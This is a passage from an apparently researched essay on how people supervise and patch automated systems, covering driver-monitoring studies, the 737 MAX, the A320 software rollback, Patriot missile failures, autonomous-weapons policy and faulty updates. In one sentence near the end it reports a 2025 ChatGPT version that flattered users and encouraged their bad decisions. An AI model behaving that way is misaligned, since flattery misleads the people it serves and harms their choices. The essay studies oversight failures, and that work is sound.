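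The two results may be compatible. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors (their rate while using it was 26.7 per cent), so they may never have come to depend on it. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. Its margin of error for the experienced group extends down to a rate of about 23 per cent, close to the Polish figure.

Beginners may even learn from the machine. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on several quality measures when working independently, though the study covered only six doctors. Together, these studies make loss of skill a real possibility, but its size is unknown. They also cover months of use, whereas Bainbridge was writing about whole careers.

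### What improves supervision

Rest has the clearest benefit. Mackworth's half-hour break fully restored performance, and in another early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Telling people how well they were doing also helped, but urging them to pay attention or warning them to expect more signals at a particular time did not. An operations centre could easily rotate its staff, but a driver alone in a car can take a break from supervising only by turning the automation off and driving for a while.

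Interest in the task may help a little. In the study by Schwartzman and colleagues, each extra point of motivation on a nine-point scale was associated with about a fifth less growth in mind-wandering, but motivation had no clear effect on the decline in accuracy.

Practice on known faults is promising because real ones are rare. According to the National Academies, several experiments found that people who trained with frequent signals later detected more than people who trained with rare ones, even when signals were rare in the test. The finding that one takeover speeds up the next also suggests that practice helps. An employer could mix recorded faults into a supervisor's normal work and report the score afterwards, which would also provide feedback. But the experiments were short, so it's unclear how often people would need to repeat the training.

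Better alerts help a supervisor who has stopped looking. A sound or vibration can reach someone whose eyes are on a phone, and the National Academies report that people detect more when a signal comes through sight and hearing together. More alerts, or earlier ones, are not always better. Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over better when they have somewhat more time than they need, but worse when they have far too much, partly because a very early request can look like a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. The idea is sensible, but researchers still have to show that a car can make this prediction reliably.

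Driver monitoring changes behaviour, though not always in the intended way. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 drivers who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. If the car sensed no force on the steering wheel, it flashed a light, then added beeps, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The researchers analysed 3,858 of these reminders.

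Over the month the drivers learned to respond faster, so fewer reminders escalated and lockouts (16 in all) became rarer. But the drivers also looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities, which triggered more first-stage reminders. They seem to have learned how long they could ignore the road before the reminders escalated. A carmaker that counted only escalated warnings would have wrongly concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

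Mueller and colleagues are optimistic about this, because people who learn a system's limits so quickly would presumably learn stricter ones too. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers, calls for more robust safeguards for the same reason. In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 driver-assistance systems. Quartz reported that one was adequate, two were marginal and 11, including Tesla's, were poor.

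The Tesla study was small, and 12 of its 14 drivers were men. The cars also used 12 software versions during the study, some of which may have changed Autopilot, and the researchers did not try to separate the effects of the updates from the effects of experience. Any field study of supervision that lasts several months has this problem if the machine receives patches, because the supervisor may be adapting to a machine that is changing.

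Breaks, practice and alerts are meant to make the person faster or more attentive. The machine can also slow down while it waits, which gives an ordinary person more time. In the earlier example of a stalled truck 120 metres ahead, a car at 65 mph hit the truck because its supervisor took three seconds to respond. If the car had warned the supervisor and started braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, when it was 120 metres away, it would have travelled 78 metres in those three seconds and slowed to about 52 mph. The supervisor could then have braked hard and stopped it in another 38 metres, about 4 metres short of the truck.

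This gain is a calculation, not an experimental result. The Tesla study doesn't separate the effect of the slowdown from the effects of the beeps and the lockout, and Autopilot slowed the car only after the driver ignored the earlier reminders. Slowing down at the first warning would help more, but it would annoy drivers whenever the warning was false, and a car that brakes for no visible reason on a motorway may be hit from behind. Like remote assistance, slowing down doesn't help when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction.

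## The Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A320

Airline pilots should be better supervisors than most of the people in those experiments. They train for failures, two of them share a cockpit, and both are likely to be alert just after take-off. Even so, two crews lost control of Boeing 737 MAX airliners in October 2018 and March 2019 when automatic flight-control software kept lowering the nose, and 346 people died. Boeing's patch came too late to prevent the second crash. By contrast, in November 2025 airlines removed a suspect software version from nearly all of about 6,000 Airbus A320-family aircraft in three days.

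### How one sensor kept pushing the nose down

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. At a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air), the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up, which brings a plane closer to a stall. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to counter this. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust the same surface with switches on the control wheel to trim the plane, so they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column.

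In the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), investigators describe how the original version worked:

1. MCAS became active when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted, and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold.
2. It moved the stabilizer in the nose-down direction. On the two fatal flights, the first movement lasted nine or ten seconds.
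3. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches.
4. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot finished trimming, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

When the sensor works, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle, and MCAS then returns the stabilizer to its original position. But if the sensor reads far too high, the measured angle can stay above the threshold whatever the plane does, and the cycle continues until the pilots stop it.

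Each MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. Boeing had already put a safer MCAS on a military tanker, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, had less power to lower the nose, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

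Boeing also strengthened the MAX version of MCAS late in development. At first, it could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at those speeds too. If pilots undid only part of each push, the remaining error would now build up quickly. Hypothetically, if they undid 2 degrees of every 2.5-degree push, the stabilizer would be 2.5 degrees out of position after five pushes, as far as if they had ignored one push completely.

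### The pilot as a safety feature

Boeing knew that MCAS might activate by mistake, and relied on the pilots to deal with it. The company told the NTSB that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted stabilizer movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls. They would then take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls and, if the movement continued, follow the runaway stabilizer procedure: hold the column firmly, set two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, and trim by hand.

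Boeing checked this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. It did not simulate the sensor fault that could set MCAS off, so the pilots did not face the other alarms such a fault produces. Boeing rated an unwanted activation as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic", and kept that rating after it strengthened MCAS in 2016.

The House committee notes that this rating was too low to require redundant features such as a second sensor. Because Boeing counted on the crew to catch a failure, it was able to approve a design in which a single faulty sensor could cause one.

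Boeing had some evidence that pilots might not respond quickly to MCAS. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took ten seconds to respond to an activation, and Boeing did not tell the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020). An airline pilot caught by surprise would probably take even longer. On the Lion Air flights, a whole activation lasted about ten seconds. If the stabilizer moves 2.5 degrees in that time at a steady rate, a pilot who responds in four seconds has 1 degree of unwanted movement to correct, while one who takes ten has the full 2.5.

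### What the crews faced

On Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the plane lifted off from Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also disagreed with the first officer's. The same false reading caused all these signs, but none of them pointed to the stabilizer. The crew were already dealing with them when they retracted the flaps and MCAS began to act.

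After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, the crew extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS from acting. The House committee found that Boeing had not informed pilots about MCAS, so the crew had little chance of recognising that the flaps had disabled it. They retracted the flaps, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The crew countered each push, but the last few only partly. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

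On the plane's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same sensor error and saved the plane. After several nose-down pushes, they noticed that the plane was trimming itself, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. When he returned the switches to normal, the problem came back almost immediately, so he turned the electric trim off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

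After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB's account does not mention him reporting the automatic trimming. The next crew took off with the sensor still misreading.

The NTSB said that it did not analyse the actions of the accident crews in its report, so the report neither supports nor rules out the conclusion that better pilots would have prevented the crash. It did find that the crews of all three flights with this failure (the two Lion Air flights and a later Ethiopian Airlines flight) responded differently from one another, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, spoke of "a gap" between those assumptions and what crews experienced with several alarms at once. Even the crew that landed safely needed several pushes to recognise the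 problem, and briefly switched MCAS back on. Relying on crews to do better than this is a poor substitute for comparing two sensors.

### Instructions to pilots before the patch

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the MAX flight manual. The addition described the repeated nose-down movements and heavier controls that a false sensor reading could cause. It included instructions for pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them set for the rest of the flight.

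This was quick and gave pilots information they had needed. But the planes kept flying with the original software, so until Boeing finished a patch, the FAA was relying on the same human response that had just failed.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash. Its left sensor soon read 59 degrees higher than its right, and the crew had the same alarms as the Lion Air pilots, plus a general caution alert. The first MCAS push lasted nine seconds. The captain began correcting the trim about three seconds after the push ended, but undid only part of the change. He fully countered the second push, but the plane was still out of trim from the first.

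The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the FAA had instructed. This stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had turned the power back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

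The instructions probably helped this crew choose the right switches, but they could not help much with the alarms or with the pull needed to hold the nose up once the aircraft was out of trim. The order of actions also mattered, because a crew that cuts power to the electric trim before restoring the trim has to finish restoring it by hand.

Regulators grounded the MAX later that month. If they had done so in November, the second crash would not have happened. Relying on pilots again is hard to defend, even without hindsight. By 7 November the FAA knew enough to describe how one false reading could lead to repeated nose-down trim, and a professional crew had just failed to cope with it. In the FAA's defence, its guidance allowed manufacturers to assume a prompt response from pilots, and Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models.

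### What the new software changed

In 2019, the FAA's deputy administrator, Dan Elwell, told Congress about the main changes to MCAS (air101, 2019). The new MCAS takes readings from both sensors and cannot operate if the readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It can also operate only once, unless the problem has been "completely resolved".

The two sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so comparing them would have been enough to keep MCAS from acting on any of these flights. The comparison required no extra sensor, since every MAX already had two. A plane with a faulty sensor flies without MCAS, but this drawback seems minor because MCAS matters mainly near a stall and airline pilots seldom go near one.

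With these changes, a single bad sensor no longer creates an emergency for the pilots to solve. The NTSB also wanted manufacturers to stop making untested assumptions about pilots. In September 2019, it recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that a failure could set off, on other airliners as well as the MAX. It also asked for displays that show pilots which action to take first. The board noted a similar problem on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed in 2009 after a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify blocked airspeed probes.

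Boeing was still revising the software that month. A year later, regulators were only preparing to certify the plane to fly again, according to Business Traveler USA's *Congressional Report on 737 MAX Mismanagement Released* (2020). The MAX has since returned to service.

### The A320 incident

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a summary by the French investigation agency BEA, reports that the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pilots would have had barely enough time to react before the autopilot did. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of official accident records, shows that the plane lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and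 the crew diverted to Tampa.

Airbus suspected the computers that control the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. In *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus told airlines that software version L104 left one type of these computers vulnerable to solar flares, and that earlier versions were not affected. If Airbus is right, L104 contained a regression. In the worst case, the elevators could move by themselves and put more load on the aircraft than its structure could bear.

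Software can make a computer more sensitive to radiation. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor, turning a 0 into a 1. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that designers usually guard against this by having several computers do the same calculation and outvote one that is wrong. Software can add protection by keeping three copies of important data. Daniels, who worked on the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380, suspects that L104 added a function without enough of this cross-checking, but he can only guess because Airbus has not published the details.

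Experts also disagree about where the particle came from, if there was one. Airbus (2025) blamed intense solar radiation. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, said that solar radiation was unremarkable that day and that a cosmic ray from a distant exploding star was more likely (*Struck by a cosmic ray*, Space.com). The source hardly affects the remedy, because either kind of particle can flip a bit, but it does matter for when the remedy is applied. Less than two weeks after the incident, while airlines were still flying with L104, a solar flare raised radiation at flight altitudes to potentially dangerous levels for several days.

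### Three days to change the fleet

On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to return the affected aircraft to the previous version, L103+, before their next flight. European and American regulators made this mandatory the same day. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the current version of the European order, makes an exception only for up to three flights without passengers to a place where the work can be done.

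The order affected about 6,000 of the 11,300 A320-family aircraft in operation, and about two-thirds of those needed only a return to older software, according to industry sources in Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). CTV News' *Europe's Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* carried an estimate that more than 1,000, or at least one in six, might need new hardware. The work was smaller than airlines had feared. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting, according to Airbus (2025). Either fewer planes needed new computers than estimated, or airlines found replacements quickly.

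Reuters' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus* (2025) reports that technicians carried a device called a data loader into each cockpit and uploaded the old version by cable rather than over the air, to keep out hackers. At least one major airline did not have enough loaders. The alert also lacked serial numbers, so airlines first had to work out which of their planes had L104, and industry sources said that Airbus had no complete live record.

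The disruption varied between airlines. EasyJet and Wizz Air finished the software update over the weekend without cancelling a flight. JetBlue expected to cancel about 20 flights on the Monday, and the Colombian airline Avianca stopped taking bookings for dates up to 8 December.

### Why Airbus could move faster

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Airbus A320 family |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the first known accident or incident | 189 deaths | 22 minor injuries |
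| First measure | Instructions to pilots, after 9 days | Grounding until modified, after 29 days |
| Earlier version to return to | None | L103+ |
| Time until the aircraft could fly with a remedy | More than 22 months | 32 days for nearly all of them |

The biggest difference was that Airbus had an earlier software version to go back to. L103+ had already flown with passengers, so airlines could reinstall it without waiting for engineers to write and test a new one. The MAX was the first commercial aircraft with MCAS, and Boeing had replaced the weaker design before the plane entered service. Removing MCAS would have brought back the handling problem Boeing added it to solve.

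A rollback also requires less certainty about the cause. Airbus needed good reason to suspect L104, but it did not need to know which line of code was wrong or where the particle came from. The NTSB's preliminary account called the software design only a "possible contributing factor", and Boeing's engineers could hardly have written a new MCAS on that basis.

Airbus' documents describe L104 as supporting a package named "Safety Beyond Standard", so the rollback may have removed some safety improvements. EASA's July 2026 directive still bars L104 from the affected aircraft, but lets airlines install later Airbus-approved versions without the fault.

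The rollback also made grounding cheap. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours of labour per plane, at a cost of $255, for about 550 American aircraft, or about $140,000 in total, not counting parts or cancelled flights. A regulator can order such a grounding on an unproven suspicion because most of the planes will be flying again within a day or two. Grounding the MAX in November 2018 would have meant stopping a new airliner with no date for its return.

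This helps explain why the MAX kept flying after 189 deaths while A320s stopped flying after 22 minor injuries, but it is a bad way to set priorities. The lack of a quick remedy makes a grounding more expensive without making the plane safer. Regulators may also have learned from the MAX. Industry executives told Reuters that the weekend of the Airbus grounding showed how much the industry's approach had changed since then.

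Even for Airbus, installing the software took less time than the steps before it. The company and the investigators took 29 days to get from the incident to the order, and airlines then changed almost the whole fleet in three days. Waymo was installing new software in stages, so it took 12 days to send its school bus hotfix wirelessly to about 3,000 cars, four times as long as airlines took to change roughly twice as many aircraft by hand.

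### Software that does not learn

Neither MCAS nor the A320's elevator software learns from data, so engineers can patch either one without the side effects of retraining. They can feed the sensor readings from the Lion Air flight into the new MCAS and confirm that it stays off. In this respect the MAX was easier to fix than a robotaxi, but the fix still took far too long to prevent the second crash.

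Rollback should work about as well for a learned system. A trained model is a set of stored numbers, and reinstalling the old numbers brings back the old behaviour, provided the surrounding software is also the same. The main difficulty is that the world may have changed since the old version was tested. An A320 flies through the same air as it did before L104, but a robotaxi with last year's software may meet new road layouts, or streets that the company did not serve at the time.

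## Patriot missile batteries in 1991 and 2003

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the US Army took ten days to get a finished software patch from the United States to a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, compared with the three days airlines took to change the software in nearly all of the suspect A320s. The Patriot patch arrived on 26 February. The day before, the battery had not fired at an Iraqi Scud missile that came down in the area it was defending. The missile hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

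A Patriot battery uses a radar, a control station and eight launchers to shoot down aircraft and missiles. At Dhahran in 1991, the battery failed to fire when it should have. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft while under the supervision of people who had the power to stop the system.

### The clock error at Dhahran

The fullest account of the 1991 failure is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. When Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next, and the system looks only in a small area around that point, called the "range gate". If it finds the object there, it tracks it as a Scud. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time.

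The computer counted time in tenths of a second and then converted the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, much as one third has none in decimals, and the computer had only 24 bits in which to store a number. GAO's error figures match a stored value of 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608, which is slightly less than a tenth:

error per count = 0.1 − 0.0999999046 = about 0.0000000954 seconds

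counts in 100 hours = 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000

clock error after 100 hours = about 0.343 seconds

A third of a second matters a great deal when the target is a Scud. GAO calculated how far the range gate moved away from the missile:

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
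| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 mph that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be closer to 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because the system would lose its target after about 20 hours of running, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The Army had bought the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft, which fly at up to about 1,500 mph, and expected crews to move it every few hours. Each move would have restarted the clock, and slower targets would have made any error smaller. In Saudi Arabia, crews kept the batteries in one place to defend airfields and ports against much faster missiles. This part of the software had not changed, but its designers had not planned for these conditions.

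### Two weeks' warning

US Army commanders decided against attaching data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours.

The office wrote a correction and released it on 16 February, five days later. On 21 February it told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without specifying how long, and that new software was on its way.

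The Israeli data showed a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. Because the shift grows in proportion to running time, it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours, at which point the system cannot track a Scud. Nobody at the office calculated this, because officials assumed that no crew would leave the system running for so long.

As an interim remedy, crews could restart the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Doing this every eight hours would have kept the shift at 20 per cent or below, with less than five minutes of lost cover a day. Installing a patch took a battery out of action for at least an hour or two.

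The battery had been running for 100 hours at the time of the attack, so it had last restarted on about 21 February, the day of the message. If the message had told crews to restart every eight hours, the battery could probably have tracked the Scud with the old software. Instead, by GAO's figures, it could not track any Scud for roughly the last 80 hours before the attack.

Army papers described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) differ from GAO's account on two points. They indicate that the Army did not alert operators in the field to the problem, and that the new software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, but nobody installed it in this battery until after the attack. The accounts may be compatible, since a message to "users" might not have reached the crews, and a tape that had reached the country still had to get to Dhahran. On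 either account, delivering the patch took longer than writing it.

The battalion commander, Major Larry Hollars, was watching a monitor in his bunker as the Scud came within about 20 miles of the air base, and he could see that the battery's radar was not tracking it. At 3,750 mph, a missile covers 20 miles in 19 seconds. Even if he had known that a restart would cure the fault, restarting would have taken at least three times that long.

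### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only when an operator authorises it, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on its author's more than 35 years of work with the system as a psychologist, much of it for the Army. Engineers took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where many friendly aircraft fly, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. It reversed that guidance after 1991 because ballistic missiles leave crews so little time to respond.

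The first shooting took place over Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. An RAF Tornado was descending towards its base when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent a coded radio signal requesting identification, received no reply, and fired. The Patriot missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

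The Patriot software classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including whether they answered an identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were meant to cover those used worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had, and were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. The aircraft did not answer because its encrypted transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. A simpler, unencrypted code might still have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded those codes.

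The crew had little other information. MIT Technology Review describes a control station that displays the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. The icons do not show how strong the evidence is. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of aircraft in the area.

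Accounts differ widely on how long the crew had. The British inquiry gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. They may be counting from different moments, such as when the symbol first appeared and when the crew had checked it. The inquiry thought waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had been right, a crew that waited would have risked being hit.

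After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any shot. Patriot units left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

This safeguard contributed to the second shooting. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare the launchers. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile searched for the nonexistent target and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

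The standby rule turned an order to get ready into an order to fire, even though it appeared to restore human approval. An interim restriction can therefore introduce a regression in the crew's procedures rather than in the code, so it needs testing just as a patch does.

### What the inquiries found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It thought this design suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of the war, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

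With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very low error rate is dangerous. US Patriot units mistakenly fired at two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in every 20,000. But they fired at only 11 targets in the whole campaign, so those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of their engagements. An operator told that the system was almost never wrong could easily have missed the difference between these two rates.

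The board wanted more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also asked for repairs to the identification system, which had performed badly in exercises for years, and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors seem especially useful because they would protect an aircraft with a failed transponder without requiring a crew to make a better decision in a few seconds.

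The British inquiry likewise listed firing doctrine and training among the causes. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not practised recognising false alarms. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills for tracking everything else in the air had "atrophied". Hawley reports that the Army's own board of inquiry concluded that the system was too deadly to entrust to crews so poorly trained.

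The Army had already seen the problem in several operational tests, where the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Later upgrades did not fully correct this, and the training did not mention it. Hawley had warned about over-reliance on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper. After the shootings, a general asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Experiments on automation bias and vigilance give little reason to think anyone can do this reliably.

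In 2006 the Army tested a software patch meant to correct many of the failings of 2003, along with a new command post meant to give officers a better picture of the airspace. During the test, crews still shot down friendly aircraft, or came close to it, far too often. The crews had not reached their training goals, so it is hard to say how much the software contributed. But the patch had made the supervisors' job harder, and the Army's evaluators concluded that the new version required more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided.

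According to Hawley, by 2017 the Army was teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. But it had not lengthened their training much, and crews still moved on to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

### The argument for letting the machine fire

Hawley criticises how the Army used the automatic mode, but he doesn't want to abolish it. If many ballistic missiles arrive together, people who must approve each shot will fall behind. For example, if 20 missiles arrived within a minute and an officer needed ten seconds for each, the officer could deal with only six of them in that minute.

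The 2003 war offers some evidence for this view. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of those missiles did damage. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since there would often have been too little time to get permission. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how the restriction would have affected missile defense.

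An opinion article in The Cipher Brief also argues for faster weapons, on the grounds that an army that waits for human decisions will lose to one that does not. The author is most confident of this in cyber defence, where a mistake is less likely to kill anyone, and concedes that nobody has yet gathered the evidence needed to trust most autonomous military systems.

### The argument that a veto can be empty

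The same article explains the opposing worry well. There is little point in using a machine if a reviewer repeats all of its work, but there may be little point in having a reviewer who doesn't. A reviewer who repeats only some of the work can usefully catch obvious mistakes, but cannot confirm that the machine's reasoning was right.

Its main example is Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used to generate lists of targets in Gaza. The article cites reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call that operators were under extreme pressure to strike quickly and approved targets they had no real means of checking. The Israeli military has disputed the reporting. If the reporting is accurate, the software determined most of the results, even though people formally made every decision.

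The case for speed is much weaker here than in missile defence. A Patriot crew that waits too long may die, along with the people it is protecting. An officer who spends another hour checking a name on a list will usually lose, at worst, a chance to strike. The pressure on the officer comes largely from the pace that commanders set, which they can change.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and since revised, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) points out that this phrase has never been clearly defined. Hawley has the same complaint about an older rule that required "positive human control" of Patriot. In his experience,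 officials considered the rule satisfied if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

The Pentagon said in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. In the usual sense of "in the loop", this is untrue of Patriot's automatic mode, which needs no approval to fire. The statement is especially hard to reconcile with the F/A-18 case, in which the officer who gave the order did not intend to fire.

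On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The order also requires the military to adopt AI faster and reverses several of the previous administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns that a hurried revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The order followed a dispute in which, according to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic for refusing to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

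Any revision has to define what counts as a weapon. CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the definition should cover the software that selects targets as well as the drone or missile that hits them. This would be an improvement, because a rule that covered only the missile could treat a system like Lavender as office software, even though Lavender may have more influence over who dies than the missile does.

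The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules on 10 June, in a draft of the annual defence bill. The rules require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. The draft also bars autonomous systems from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Abroad, a growing number of governments and campaign groups want regulation or an outright ban, according to the Congressional Research Service.

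The Patriot system used in 2003 would have met several of the committee's requirements. Operators supervised it and could halt an engagement or abort a missile in flight. The draft's testing provisions would probably have helped more. They require trials in realistic conditions and a central record of failures and near misses, which might have made the Army's earlier test results harder to ignore. But the Pentagon office that would oversee this testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

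When a weapon must act within seconds, the most important judgement comes before the shot, when someone decides where to switch on the automatic mode, against which targets, and with which aircraft nearby. The Cipher Brief article argues that responsibility should also shift towards the developers, testers and commanders who decide what a system may do. After the F/A-18 shooting, however, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had given the order, on the grounds that he could have aborted the missile after launch.

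## Updates that caused failures at Knight Capital, CrowdStrike and OpenAI

Sometimes a software update itself causes the failure. In 2012 a software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a file that crashed about 8.5 million computers. In 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged their bad decisions.

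### Old code on the eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Knight's order router, SMARS, split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. Knight wrote new SMARS code so its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was starting on 1 August 2012.

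The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight reused the yes-or-no marker on an order, called a flag, that had once switched on Power Peg. A "yes" started the new function on servers with the new code, but it started Power Peg on any server that still had the old code.

Power Peg was no longer safe to run. It had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After that, if Power Peg ran, it would keep sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded.

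Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and Knight did not require a second person to check. A staged rollout like this can only reveal faults in what the machines do while it lasts, and the servers presumably received no flagged orders during those days because the exchange's programme had not begun.

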